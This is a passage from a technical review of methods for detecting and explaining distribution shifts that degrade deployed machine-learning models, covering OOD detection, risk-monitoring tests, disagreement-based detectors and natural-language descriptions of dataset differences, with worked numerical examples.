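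They also examined several proposed remedies. Training the model to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only when the new inputs resembled the outliers used in training. Larger models helped, but even with the largest model's features, no method could separate some of the OOD images.

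A better generative model can be a worse detector, because detection depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) and the model estimates only p(x). Suppose normal inputs have mean 0 and OOD inputs have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives low likelihoods to normal inputs around −2 as well as to OOD inputs around 2. A model with a mean far below zero fits the normal data badly, but its likelihoods rank inputs in the best possible order for detection, with larger values less likely.

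One response is that some of the failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark whose OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, since even with a correct benchmark, a model's uncertainty about an input is different from whether the input came from the training distribution.

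Another response is that users may care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about where the input came from. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) says OOD scores are meant to keep a system from trusting predictions on OOD inputs, and calls for evaluating OOD detection and error prediction together. The aerial images support this view. The ResNet-18 still classified about 84% of the UC Merced images correctly, so a perfect OOD detector would have rejected predictions that were mostly correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that the maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%. However, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods optimized for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting errors, so a good OOD benchmark result is weak evidence that a method predicts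 errors well.

Benchmark results may not carry over to other models or data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network and found that many detectors worked less well when the training method changed. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at OOD detection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector tuned on examples from one OOD dataset may learn to recognize that dataset, and recommends testing it on a dataset not used for tuning. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark with 264 settings for predicting material properties, every detector trained without OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

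### Refusing an input or reviewing the model

A score for a single input supports a decision about that input, such as sending an X-ray to a radiologist instead of relying on the model. The developer should first check, on labelled cases, that the score identifies the model's errors. A batch alarm supports decisions about the model, such as labelling recent cases, recalibrating it or suspending its use. It does not justify rejecting a particular patient's data, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot determine whether a given example is OOD. Tests on small groups suit decisions about inputs with a common origin, such as all the images one scanner took in a morning.

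Refusing individual patients would not help with the ageing population, because each old patient looks normal. For the five black images, the solution is to remove them and repair the fault, and retraining the model would be pointless.

A hospital can use the same scores to test a batch of X-rays or a single one. If nothing has changed and the calibration set is large, about 50 of 1,000 X-rays should have conformal p-values of 5% or less. If 80 do, the excess is more than four standard errors, which is a reason to review the model even though most of those 80 X-rays may be ordinary.

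## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, from 2019

The COIL-100 dataset contains photographs of 100 objects from many angles. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the source and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the target. Their tests detected this shift, and detected none when the researchers shuffled all the views between the two samples. But the new angles did not reduce the object classifier's accuracy, so the classifier could safely have stayed in use.

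A two-sample test cannot show whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it worsens the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. This limitation matters more as samples grow. In the age example, the model is wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. If the share of old patients rises from 20% to 20.5%, the error rate rises from 8% to 8.075%, which no hospital would care about. A test will rarely detect this change with 1,000 patients in each sample, but with a million in each, the change is nearly nine standard errors and the p-value is practically zero.

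### Labelling the most unusual examples

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a check that needs a few target labels. An expert labels the target examples that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. If the deployed model is inaccurate on these examples, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, the check separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

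The labelled examples do not represent the whole batch, though. If a fault rotates 10% of the images, and the model is wrong on half of those but on only 2% of the rest, its error rate is about 50% on the most unusual images but 6.8% overall. The check can also miss errors on target images that look ordinary.

### Monitoring the risk itself

A more direct approach is to test the model's risk, which is another name for its expected loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, replaced the null hypothesis that nothing has changed with the hypothesis that any change is harmless:

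H₀: target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance

Their method requires true labels for target examples, although these may arrive late:

1. Measure the model's loss on labelled source examples, and compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk.
2. After each new labelled target example, or each small batch, compute a lower confidence bound L on the target risk.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

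The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so the probability that any of them ever exceeds the true target risk is at most a chosen value, such as 2.5%. If the probability that U falls below the source risk is also at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This is because, when both bounds hold and the shift is harmless, L is at most the target risk, which is at most the source risk plus the tolerance, which is at most U plus the tolerance. The method requires only a bounded loss and independent examples, and makes no assumption about the type of shift.

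Ordinary confidence bounds are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so false alarms accumulate if a hospital tests every week. A Bonferroni correction can cover an unlimited number of tests by giving the i-th test a level of 6δ/(π²i²), since these levels add up to δ. But if δ is 5%, the level falls to about 0.001% by week 52. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a confidence sequence gave tighter bounds than this correction at every sample size they considered.

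The toy pneumonia model has a source error rate of 10%. Suppose U is 12.5%, a margin of 2.5 points, which is roughly what Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained in a simulation with 1,000 source examples. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. Under the mixed shift, the error rate is 26%, so the lower bound will eventually cross the threshold. Under label shift, the error rate stays at 10% and the monitor should not raise an alarm, even though the share of patients with a shadow has nearly doubled. Under covariate shift, the error rate is 16.7%. The increase of 6.7 points exceeds the tolerance, but the error rate is still below the threshold, so the monitor will probably never detect the shift, however many target labels arrive. A larger source sample would lower the threshold.

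Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the method on altered images. For a digit classifier and a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably consider it the mildest alteration. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each CIFAR-10 image. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the true label more often than the tolerance of 5 points allowed.

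If the target distribution keeps changing, the method monitors the running risk, which is the average risk over all target examples so far. This can delay an alarm. For example, if the toy model has an error rate of 10% for its first 1,000 patients and 26% after that, the running risk does not reach 17.5% until about 880 more patients have arrived. Starting a new test at every time point avoids the delay, because the most recent tests ignore the good early period. With so many tests, a false alarm is eventually inevitable, but the average time until one is at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 patients before a false alarm, the hospital would have to set δ to 0.1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

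### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labels are often too expensive to collect in large numbers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore supplement them with guesses from another model. At each step, their estimate of the risk is the sum of two parts:

- η times the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, calculated with guessed labels
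- the average, over the labelled inputs, of the loss with the true label minus η times the loss with the guessed label

Suppose η is 1 and the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, the error rate is 14% according to the guesses and 20% according to the true labels. The guessed rate is 6 points too low there, so the estimate is 12 + 6 = 18%. Poor guesses do not bias the estimate, because their errors cancel on average between the labelled and unlabelled inputs. But they make it noisier, so the method sets η from earlier data, choosing a value near zero if the guesses are unrelated to the true losses. It then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the estimates.

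In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images a classifier received, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm in the period studied. In a second experiment, with a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. Their method's delay was therefore 20% shorter than that of the labels-only method for the classifier and 12% shorter for the language model. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for most uses.

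Both monitors that use labels depend on how the hospital chooses which cases to label. If doctors confirm diagnoses only for patients the model flags, the labelled cases are not a random sample of the batch, and the guarantee does not apply to the model's overall risk.

### Disagreement between models

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, one of the methods that use no target labels. Detectron trains additional classifiers to do well on the source data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch. If they can disagree with it more often on the new batch than on a batch of source data, Detectron raises an alarm.

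For example, suppose a model predicts illness from age alone, and the source patients are between 20 and 60 years old. Everyone under 39 is healthy, everyone over 41 is ill, and nobody is in between. The deployed model predicts illness above age 40, but any cutoff from 39 to 41 fits the source data equally well. In a batch of patients spread evenly between 39 and 41, a model with a cutoff of 41 gives the opposite prediction for half of them. The source data do not determine which model is right, so the deployed model's predictions for this batch are unreliable.

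The result also depends on which alternative models the test allows. In a batch of patients aged 80 to 90, every model with a single cutoff near 40 makes the same prediction, so the test finds no disagreement. If the test also allows models with two cutoffs, a model that predicts illness only between ages 40 and 70 fits the source data perfectly but contradicts the deployed model for every patient in the batch. With very flexible models, the test can find disagreement under almost any shift.

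Detectron needs the training data and additional training for each check. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with D3M. They train the deployed model with a probabilistic last layer that can produce many alternative sets of predictions. For each batch of data, D3M records the highest rate of disagreement between any of these sets and the model's usual predictions. It does this first for many batches of held-out source data, then for the new batch, and raises an alarm if the new rate is in the top 10% of the source rates.

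Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease data from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1, and images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of trials in which each method raised an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 examples.

| Data and batch size | Test on softmax outputs | Domain classifier | Detectron | D3M |
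|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 | 13% | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease, 50 | 46% | 98% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 7% | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 12% | 4% | 83% | 74% |
| Lymph nodes, 10 | 16% | 11% | 97% | 89% |
| Lymph nodes, 50 | 87% | 59% | 96% | 99% |

On images, disagreement was much more sensitive than the ordinary tests, but this was not so on the heart disease data with 50 patients, where D3M's results also varied greatly between runs. All three shifts in the table were harmful, so it doesn't show how often the methods raise false alarms on harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths and applied it to later half-years, in which its performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than several other methods.

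### What a disagreement alarm means

Nguyen and colleagues assume that each input has the same correct label in source and target. Under this assumption, if the deployed model gets worse in the target, at least one alternative that fits the source must disagree with it more often there than in the source. The correct labelling rule is such an alternative, provided the allowed models include it.

Disagreement does not imply harm, because the deployed model may be right and the alternative wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which it would, but no real shift can meet it. The rise in disagreement would have to be at least twice the total variation distance between source and target inputs, plus a term for the model's error, and the rise can never exceed the distance itself. An alarm therefore means that the source data no longer guarantee the model's accuracy, which is weaker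 than evidence that its accuracy has fallen.

D3M can also miss a harmful shift, because it compares only the highest rates of disagreement. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the deployed model on 15% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs, while another disagrees on 2% and 12%. The second model's increase is a sign of possible harm, but the highest rate falls from 15% to 12%, so D3M is unlikely to raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove for an idealized version of D3M that whenever the highest rate does not rise, the power is only of the order of the false-alarm rate, however large the batch.

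A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely. If the deployed model and an alternative are each wrong on at most 10% of source inputs, they can disagree on up to 20% of them. Lowering the limit to 2% reduces the maximum disagreement to 4%, which makes a rise in disagreement on the target data easier to see.

### Tabular foundation models in November 2026

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models. They take a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict labels for new rows without training on that table. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea of disagreement to these models in a method called CALD.

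CALD briefly trains the model's final layers to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while still predicting the correct labels for a small set of source examples, called the anchor. If the batch resembles the source data, these two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can achieve both, and the anchor loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is lower than in 95% of trials with source batches.

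The method's inventors tested it on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Averaging their published results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives the following rates.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
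| Test on softmax outputs | 88% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL had the best combination of these five, but its advantage over the maximum softmax probability comes from a single dataset. On census income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, CALD never raised an alarm and the softmax score always did. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD raised no alarm 50% of the time and the softmax score 52%. The comparison also favours CALD because its learning rate was chosen separately for each dataset using examples of the shift, although a single fixed rate gave similar average detection.

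CALD raises false alarms because it responds to changes anywhere in the input space, including where the model is right. If the correct labels stay the same, a shift is harmful only when inputs the model gets wrong become more common. On hospital readmission data, CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Avoiding such alarms entirely would require labels from the target data to show where the model errs.

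### Conformal test martingales

In 2021, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed using conformal test martingales to decide when to retrain a model. Their method gives each new example a conformal p-value based on its rank among all earlier examples. If nothing has changed and the method breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Ranking each example against all earlier ones avoids the dependence that arises when many inputs share one fixed calibration set.

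The monitor then bets against the p-values being evenly distributed. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a function that averages 1 under the null hypothesis, such as 2(1 − p). A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.8, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Six p-values of 0.1 in a row from the start would trigger the alarm, since 1.8⁶ is about 34.

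Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these martingales respond to any departure from the original distribution, harmful or not, and that they depend heavily on the score used to rank examples. *WATCH* (2025) uses a weighted version for adaptive monitoring. Weighting the earlier examples by q(x)/p(x) compensates for covariate shift, so input changes that the weights explain need not trigger an alarm. The monitor can detect a Y|X shift with a score based on the model's errors, which requires labels, but not with one based only on the inputs.

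### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a pure Y|X shift

Suppose doctors narrow the definition of pneumonia, so that 130 of the 260 patients with a shadow count as ill, down from 180. The toy model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, but the X-rays are the same as before. Everything a monitor can compute from them, including the model's predictions and its disagreement with other models, therefore has the same distribution. A label-free test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, whatever the size of the batch.

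A label-free method can therefore estimate harm only by assuming something about the labels. The assumptions differ:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Two-sample tests and unweighted martingales on inputs | A change in the inputs is a sign of harm |
| Weighted martingales on inputs | p(y\|x) stays fixed, and input changes that the weights explain are harmless |
| Detectron | The shift is a covariate shift |
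| D3M | The correct label for each input stays the same |
| CALD | The shift is neither a Y\|X shift nor a pure label shift |
| Schirmer and colleagues' monitor | The model that guesses the labels has suitable error rates |

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also presents a method for monitoring risk without target labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method's guarantee depends on the deployed model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A Y|X shift can ruin this calibration without changing the inputs.

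### Population changes and pipeline faults

Some apparent Y|X shifts come from errors in recording the inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably cancel. But if the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records (a failed join), it may fill in zeros for people who are listening as much as before. These false zeros look the same as real ones in the data, but subscribers with a false zero are less likely to cancel than those who really stopped listening.

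Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed cases and false alarms. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, which pairs new inputs with old labelled ones, assumes here that only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume the old F1 score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
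|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, assuming that the score had not changed was more accurate than either method.

Their October 2026 proposal, counterfactual model testing, uses records from the data pipeline to separate the causes:

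1. Find out what broke, for example from the share of failed joins or the age of stored data.
2. Introduce the same fault into older data with known labels.
3. Weight these data to match the current population, using only information the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the result and measure its performance.

Repeating the test with one fault repaired estimates how much the repair would help. When faults caused missing data in the subscription dataset, the test's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Most of these experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, which will be harder in practice.

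In a 12-week example with five simulated faults, a fault's size was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment-method records would have helped most. In week 12, updating old listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Their weighting assumes that people who match on the unaffected information still have the same distribution of other inputs and outcomes. If similar subscribers had become more likely to leave, the change would not have appeared in the inputs or the pipeline records, and the labels that could have revealed it arrived 37 days later.

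## Describing what changed between two datasets, from 2020

An engineer who receives an alarm still has to find out what changed before fixing anything. Researchers have developed several ways to describe the change, from sets of typical examples to sentences written by a language model.

### Typical examples

A domain classifier gives every input a probability of coming from the target, so an analyst can sort a batch by this probability and look at the top images. Rabanser and colleagues found the slanted sixes in MNIST this way. To check the pattern, they subtracted the average six in one set from the average six in the other. The test sixes were also more open and better centred.

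A KS test on the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (5% divided by the 784 pixels). Choosing the sixes after looking at the data made a false alarm more likely, but correcting for the ten possible digits would only lower the threshold to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶.

The inputs with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) rank first, and these can be rare. Suppose the share of old patients rises from 20% to 50% while a fault turns five images in 10,000 black. An ideal classifier ranks the black images first, because the source contains none. Old patients have a ratio of only 2.5, although their increase affects far more of the batch. The analyst must also recognize what the top examples have in common, which is easier for handwriting than for a table with hundreds of columns.

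### Locating the features that changed

For tables and sensor data, naming the columns that changed is more useful. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an intruder who replaces a sensor's signal with a recording from an earlier day. The sensor's own distribution stays the same, so a test on that sensor alone does not detect the change. Their test instead compares the distribution of feature j given all the other features, which is p(x_j|x_−j) in one dataset and q(x_j|x_−j) in the other.

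Suppose three thermometers hang in a room that is hot half the time, and each reads correctly 90% of the time. The intruder replays an old recording from the third. When the first two both read "hot", the third used to agree 89% of the time, but now agrees only 50%. Averaged over source and target readings, the probability of a thermometer's reading given the other two changes by 32 percentage points for the third thermometer and by 16 for each of the others, since the third is used to predict them. The method therefore picks the feature with the largest change. With only two thermometers, the changes would be equal, and the readings could not show which one was faulty.

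Estimating each conditional distribution separately is slow. Kulinski and colleagues instead fit a density model to each sample and compare the gradients of the log density:

∂ log p(x_j|x_−j)/∂x_j = ∂ log p(x)/∂x_j − ∂ log p(x_−j)/∂x_j = ∂ log p(x)/∂x_j

The subtracted term is zero because x_−j does not include x_j, so a single gradient of the joint density covers every feature. The test statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between the source and target gradients. In simulations with 25 sensors, using this statistic was about 30 times faster than applying the KS statistic to the same models.

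The method's success depended on mutual information, a measure of how much information the other sensors carry about the replayed one. At the highest level tested, 0.2, the method found the right sensor in 96% of attacks, and 93% of its alarms were correct. At 0.01, it found the right sensor in only 13% of attacks. Separate KS tests on each sensor found the right one in essentially no attacks at any level.

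Ordinary drift caused more serious problems. On real recordings of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths, the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not a feature had been tampered with. After Kulinski and colleagues raised the threshold to allow for normal changes over time, the test detected 9% of the attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. When they shuffled the records to remove the drift, it detected at least 83% of attacks on each dataset. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) locates shifted features by training a domain classifier and examining which columns it relies on.

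### Maps from source to target

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2022) describes how features changed, not only which ones did. It uses a transport map, a function that moves source points so that their distribution resembles the target's. Many functions can do this, so Kulinski and Inouye prefer maps that move points as little as possible, and they consider only maps a person can interpret. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount.

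Suppose half the patients in the source weigh 60 kg and half weigh 90 kg, while in the target half weigh 62 kg and half weigh 96 kg. The average is 4 kg higher in the target, but adding 4 kg to everyone leaves each group 2 kg away from its weight in the target. A two-cluster map adds 2 kg to the lighter group and 6 kg to the heavier one, which matches the target exactly.

Kulinski and Inouye measure the quality of a map by the share of the shift it explains:

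PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(P), Q) / W²(P, Q)

W² is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is (2² + 6²)/2 = 20 before any map. Adding 4 kg to everyone reduces it to 4, so that map explains 80% of the shift, while the two-cluster map explains 100%. The analyst can increase the number of clusters, k, until the improvement no longer justifies a more complicated description.

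Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments about women with comments about men, using a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. Changing how often "man", "men" and "woman" occurred explained 11% of the difference, and changing ten words explained 17%. A short list of words can therefore be easy to understand but leave most of the shift undescribed.

They also compared men and women in US census data from 1994, using age, education and whether a person earned over $50,000. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn that much. A four-cluster map showed the largest gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women. But income helped define the clusters, so the men in this group were partly selected for being high earners, and the figures do not describe all middle-aged graduates.

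A transport map can also suggest a movement that never happened. If the share of old patients rises from 20% to 50% because the clinic saw different people, the map still turns 30% of all patients from young to old. Maps are easier to interpret when the measurement itself changed, as with tissue images from different hospitals. Kulinski and Inouye trained a neural network to redraw each such image as if it came from another hospital. The resulting pairs showed that each hospital had its own staining, which was hard to see from unpaired images.

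### Descriptions in words

*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human-written and machine-written texts using a fixed list of questions about attributes such as formal language and neutral tone. This method cannot reveal differences that the list does not cover.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, had a language model propose the differences instead:

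1. A domain classifier selects texts that are typical of each group.
2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each group and completes a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidate descriptions.
3. A second model, the verifier, checks each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system keeps the five that best separate the groups.

The verifier is needed because a description based on ten texts may fit only those ten. Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the difference between the classes. A smaller GPT-3 without a verifier or special training produced a matching or nearly matching description for 7% of the datasets. Adding both raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. A dataset counted as a success if any of the five descriptions was close.

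Two datasets usually differ in several ways, and the most obvious difference may not be the one of interest. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore gave the language model a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They built 300 artificial problems in which the texts differed partly in a relevant way, such as topic, and completely in an irrelevant way, such as language. The table shows how often GPT-4's description matched the relevant difference.

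| | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With a verifier | 27% | 15% |
| Without a verifier | 8% | 5% |

On real texts, they reserved half of each collection for a final check by human raters. From 3,296 descriptions, they chose 21 that were relevant and likely to pass, and 13 (62%) did. Because they chose descriptions that were likely to pass, one should expect a lower success rate for the rest. The verifier also exaggerated some differences. It estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary than in reviews of the main airline, while the human raters found a difference of 16 points.

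*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to images with a system called VisDiff. One model captions 20 images from each set, GPT-4 proposes differences between the captions, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, ranks the proposals on all the images. On the hardest of three groups of test problems, such as telling salmon sushi from tuna sushi, the top-ranked description was right 61% of the time, and the best of the top five was right 80%. In a separate test of 50 hard problems, swapping 30% of the images between the sets reduced the top-ranked description's accuracy from 63% to 49%. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the individual captions with a structured summary of each whole set, which gave better descriptions in five of six comparisons.

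### Comparing learned concepts

VisDiff captions only small random samples, so it can miss a change that affects few images. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent images or text, take little compute to produce for a whole dataset. But *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that comparing ordinary embeddings shows how much two datasets differ but not how they differ. A sparse autoencoder converts an embedding into a much longer list in which most entries are zero and many of the nonzero entries each correspond to a recognizable concept.

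*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution of each concept in two image sets and reports those that differ most. It labels each concept with the closest of 20,000 common English words. A second branch uses a domain classifier to select the ten most characteristic images from each set, then has language models caption and compare them.

The tests gave the system pairs of photo collections that mostly looked alike. In one pair, both sets contained dogs, but only the first had dogs with surfboards and only the second had dogs with motorcycles. The distinctive photos made up between about 5% and 50% of a set. The score was the cosine similarity between the system's best answer and the true label, where 1 means the two have identical meanings.

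| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| Domain classifier and captions | 0.47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 |
| Both branches combined | 0.68 |

VisDiff did worse on rarer differences, while the autoencoder's accuracy did not depend noticeably on rarity. The autoencoder took about one hour, compared with 5.4 hours for VisDiff. The answer "pasture" scored 0.58 when the true label was "horse", so an average of 0.55 may often mean a related concept instead of the right one. The scores therefore should not be read as percentages of correct answers. The combined score is also somewhat optimistic, because Flora and colleagues report the best mixture of the two branches on the same test problems.

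On ImageNet, with over a million images, the average similarity was 0.41. The autoencoder can identify only concepts it has learned, and the tests covered objects but not style or composition.

A similar method works for text. A language model processes every text, and the analyst finds the autoencoder features that occur more often in one collection than in the other. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used this method to compare the responses of two language models, and found that simpler methods based on prompting a language model are competitive with it.

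### Changes over time

Comparing only two datasets can hide whether a change was sudden, gradual or seasonal. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that divides data into batches, such as months, and computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between every pair. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the toy pneumonia example, where the share of patients with a shadow rises from 26% to 50%, the distance is 0.21. The library draws each month as a point and places months with similar data close together. A sudden change appears as a jump, a gradual one as a steady path, and a seasonal one as a loop.

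Fernández-Narro and colleagues applied dashi to the notes from 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. The plots showed a sudden change at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its system for storing information. The plots also separated warm months from cold ones. Another change appeared in March 2020, but its source is still unknown.

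The library can also train a model on each period and test it on every other period. Models trained on the 2014 notes did worst at predicting which calls were life-threatening, but every model did unusually well on calls from 2020. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to lockdowns, which reduced the variety of emergencies and made the calls easier to classify.

### Whether a visible difference explains the drop

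Apart from dashi's tests of trained models, these methods don't use the model's loss. They rank differences by how well each distinguishes the datasets, so the top-ranked difference may be harmless, such as a change in the slant of the sixes in MNIST.

A description of how two datasets differ may not explain why a model is less accurate on one of them. ImageNetV2's creators tried to reproduce ImageNet's collection process, yet ImageNet classifiers are 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new dataset. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare the two datasets, and its top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". All of ImageNet's photos date from before 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. They suggested that this difference contributed to the drop in accuracy, but did not test whether such photos are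 harder to classify.

VisDiff found more pictures of people in some ImageNetV2 classes, but another result from Dunlap and colleagues suggests that this difference has a limited effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, two standard classifiers and their combination were between 2.5 and 3.6 points less accurate on images with people. Even if every ImageNetV2 photo included a person and no ImageNet photo did, this difference would lower accuracy by less than 4 points. Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 must have another source, unless the classifiers are also less accurate on ImageNetV2 photos than on ImageNet photos of the same kind.

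An experiment can test an explanation more directly. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues' system described spam messages in a standard dataset as containing more hyperlinks than other messages. The researchers then gave ten of their own research messages that contained links to a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. This showed that links affected the classifier's predictions, which the description alone could not show.

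Descriptions of the inputs also miss a pure Y|X shift, which leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. An analyst who has labels can compare the inputs within each class. In a simulated diabetes dataset, dashi showed that many early patients labelled as diabetic had low blood sugar, which pointed to errors in the labels.

With labels, one can also compare the inputs a model gets wrong with those it gets right, which is how Dunlap and colleagues found the weakness on images with people. But this comparison can find weaknesses that existed before the shift and did not contribute to the drop.

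## Splitting a performance drop into input and outcome parts, from 2020

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to how its creators selected the photos. Their calculation used a single measurement of each photo. In 2023, Cai and colleagues published a general method for models with many inputs.

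### Selection bias in a replicated test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected candidate photos for the new dataset from Flickr, an image-hosting site that ImageNet had also used. They then asked paid online workers which photos showed a given object. The share of workers who select a photo is its selection frequency, and classifiers are more accurate on photos with higher selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues therefore chose ten photos per class whose selection frequencies matched those they had measured for ImageNet, but classifiers were still less accurate on the new photos than on ImageNet.

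Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 photos the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. The results also did not fit overfitting to the original ImageNet test photos, which developers had used to tune their models for years. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder.

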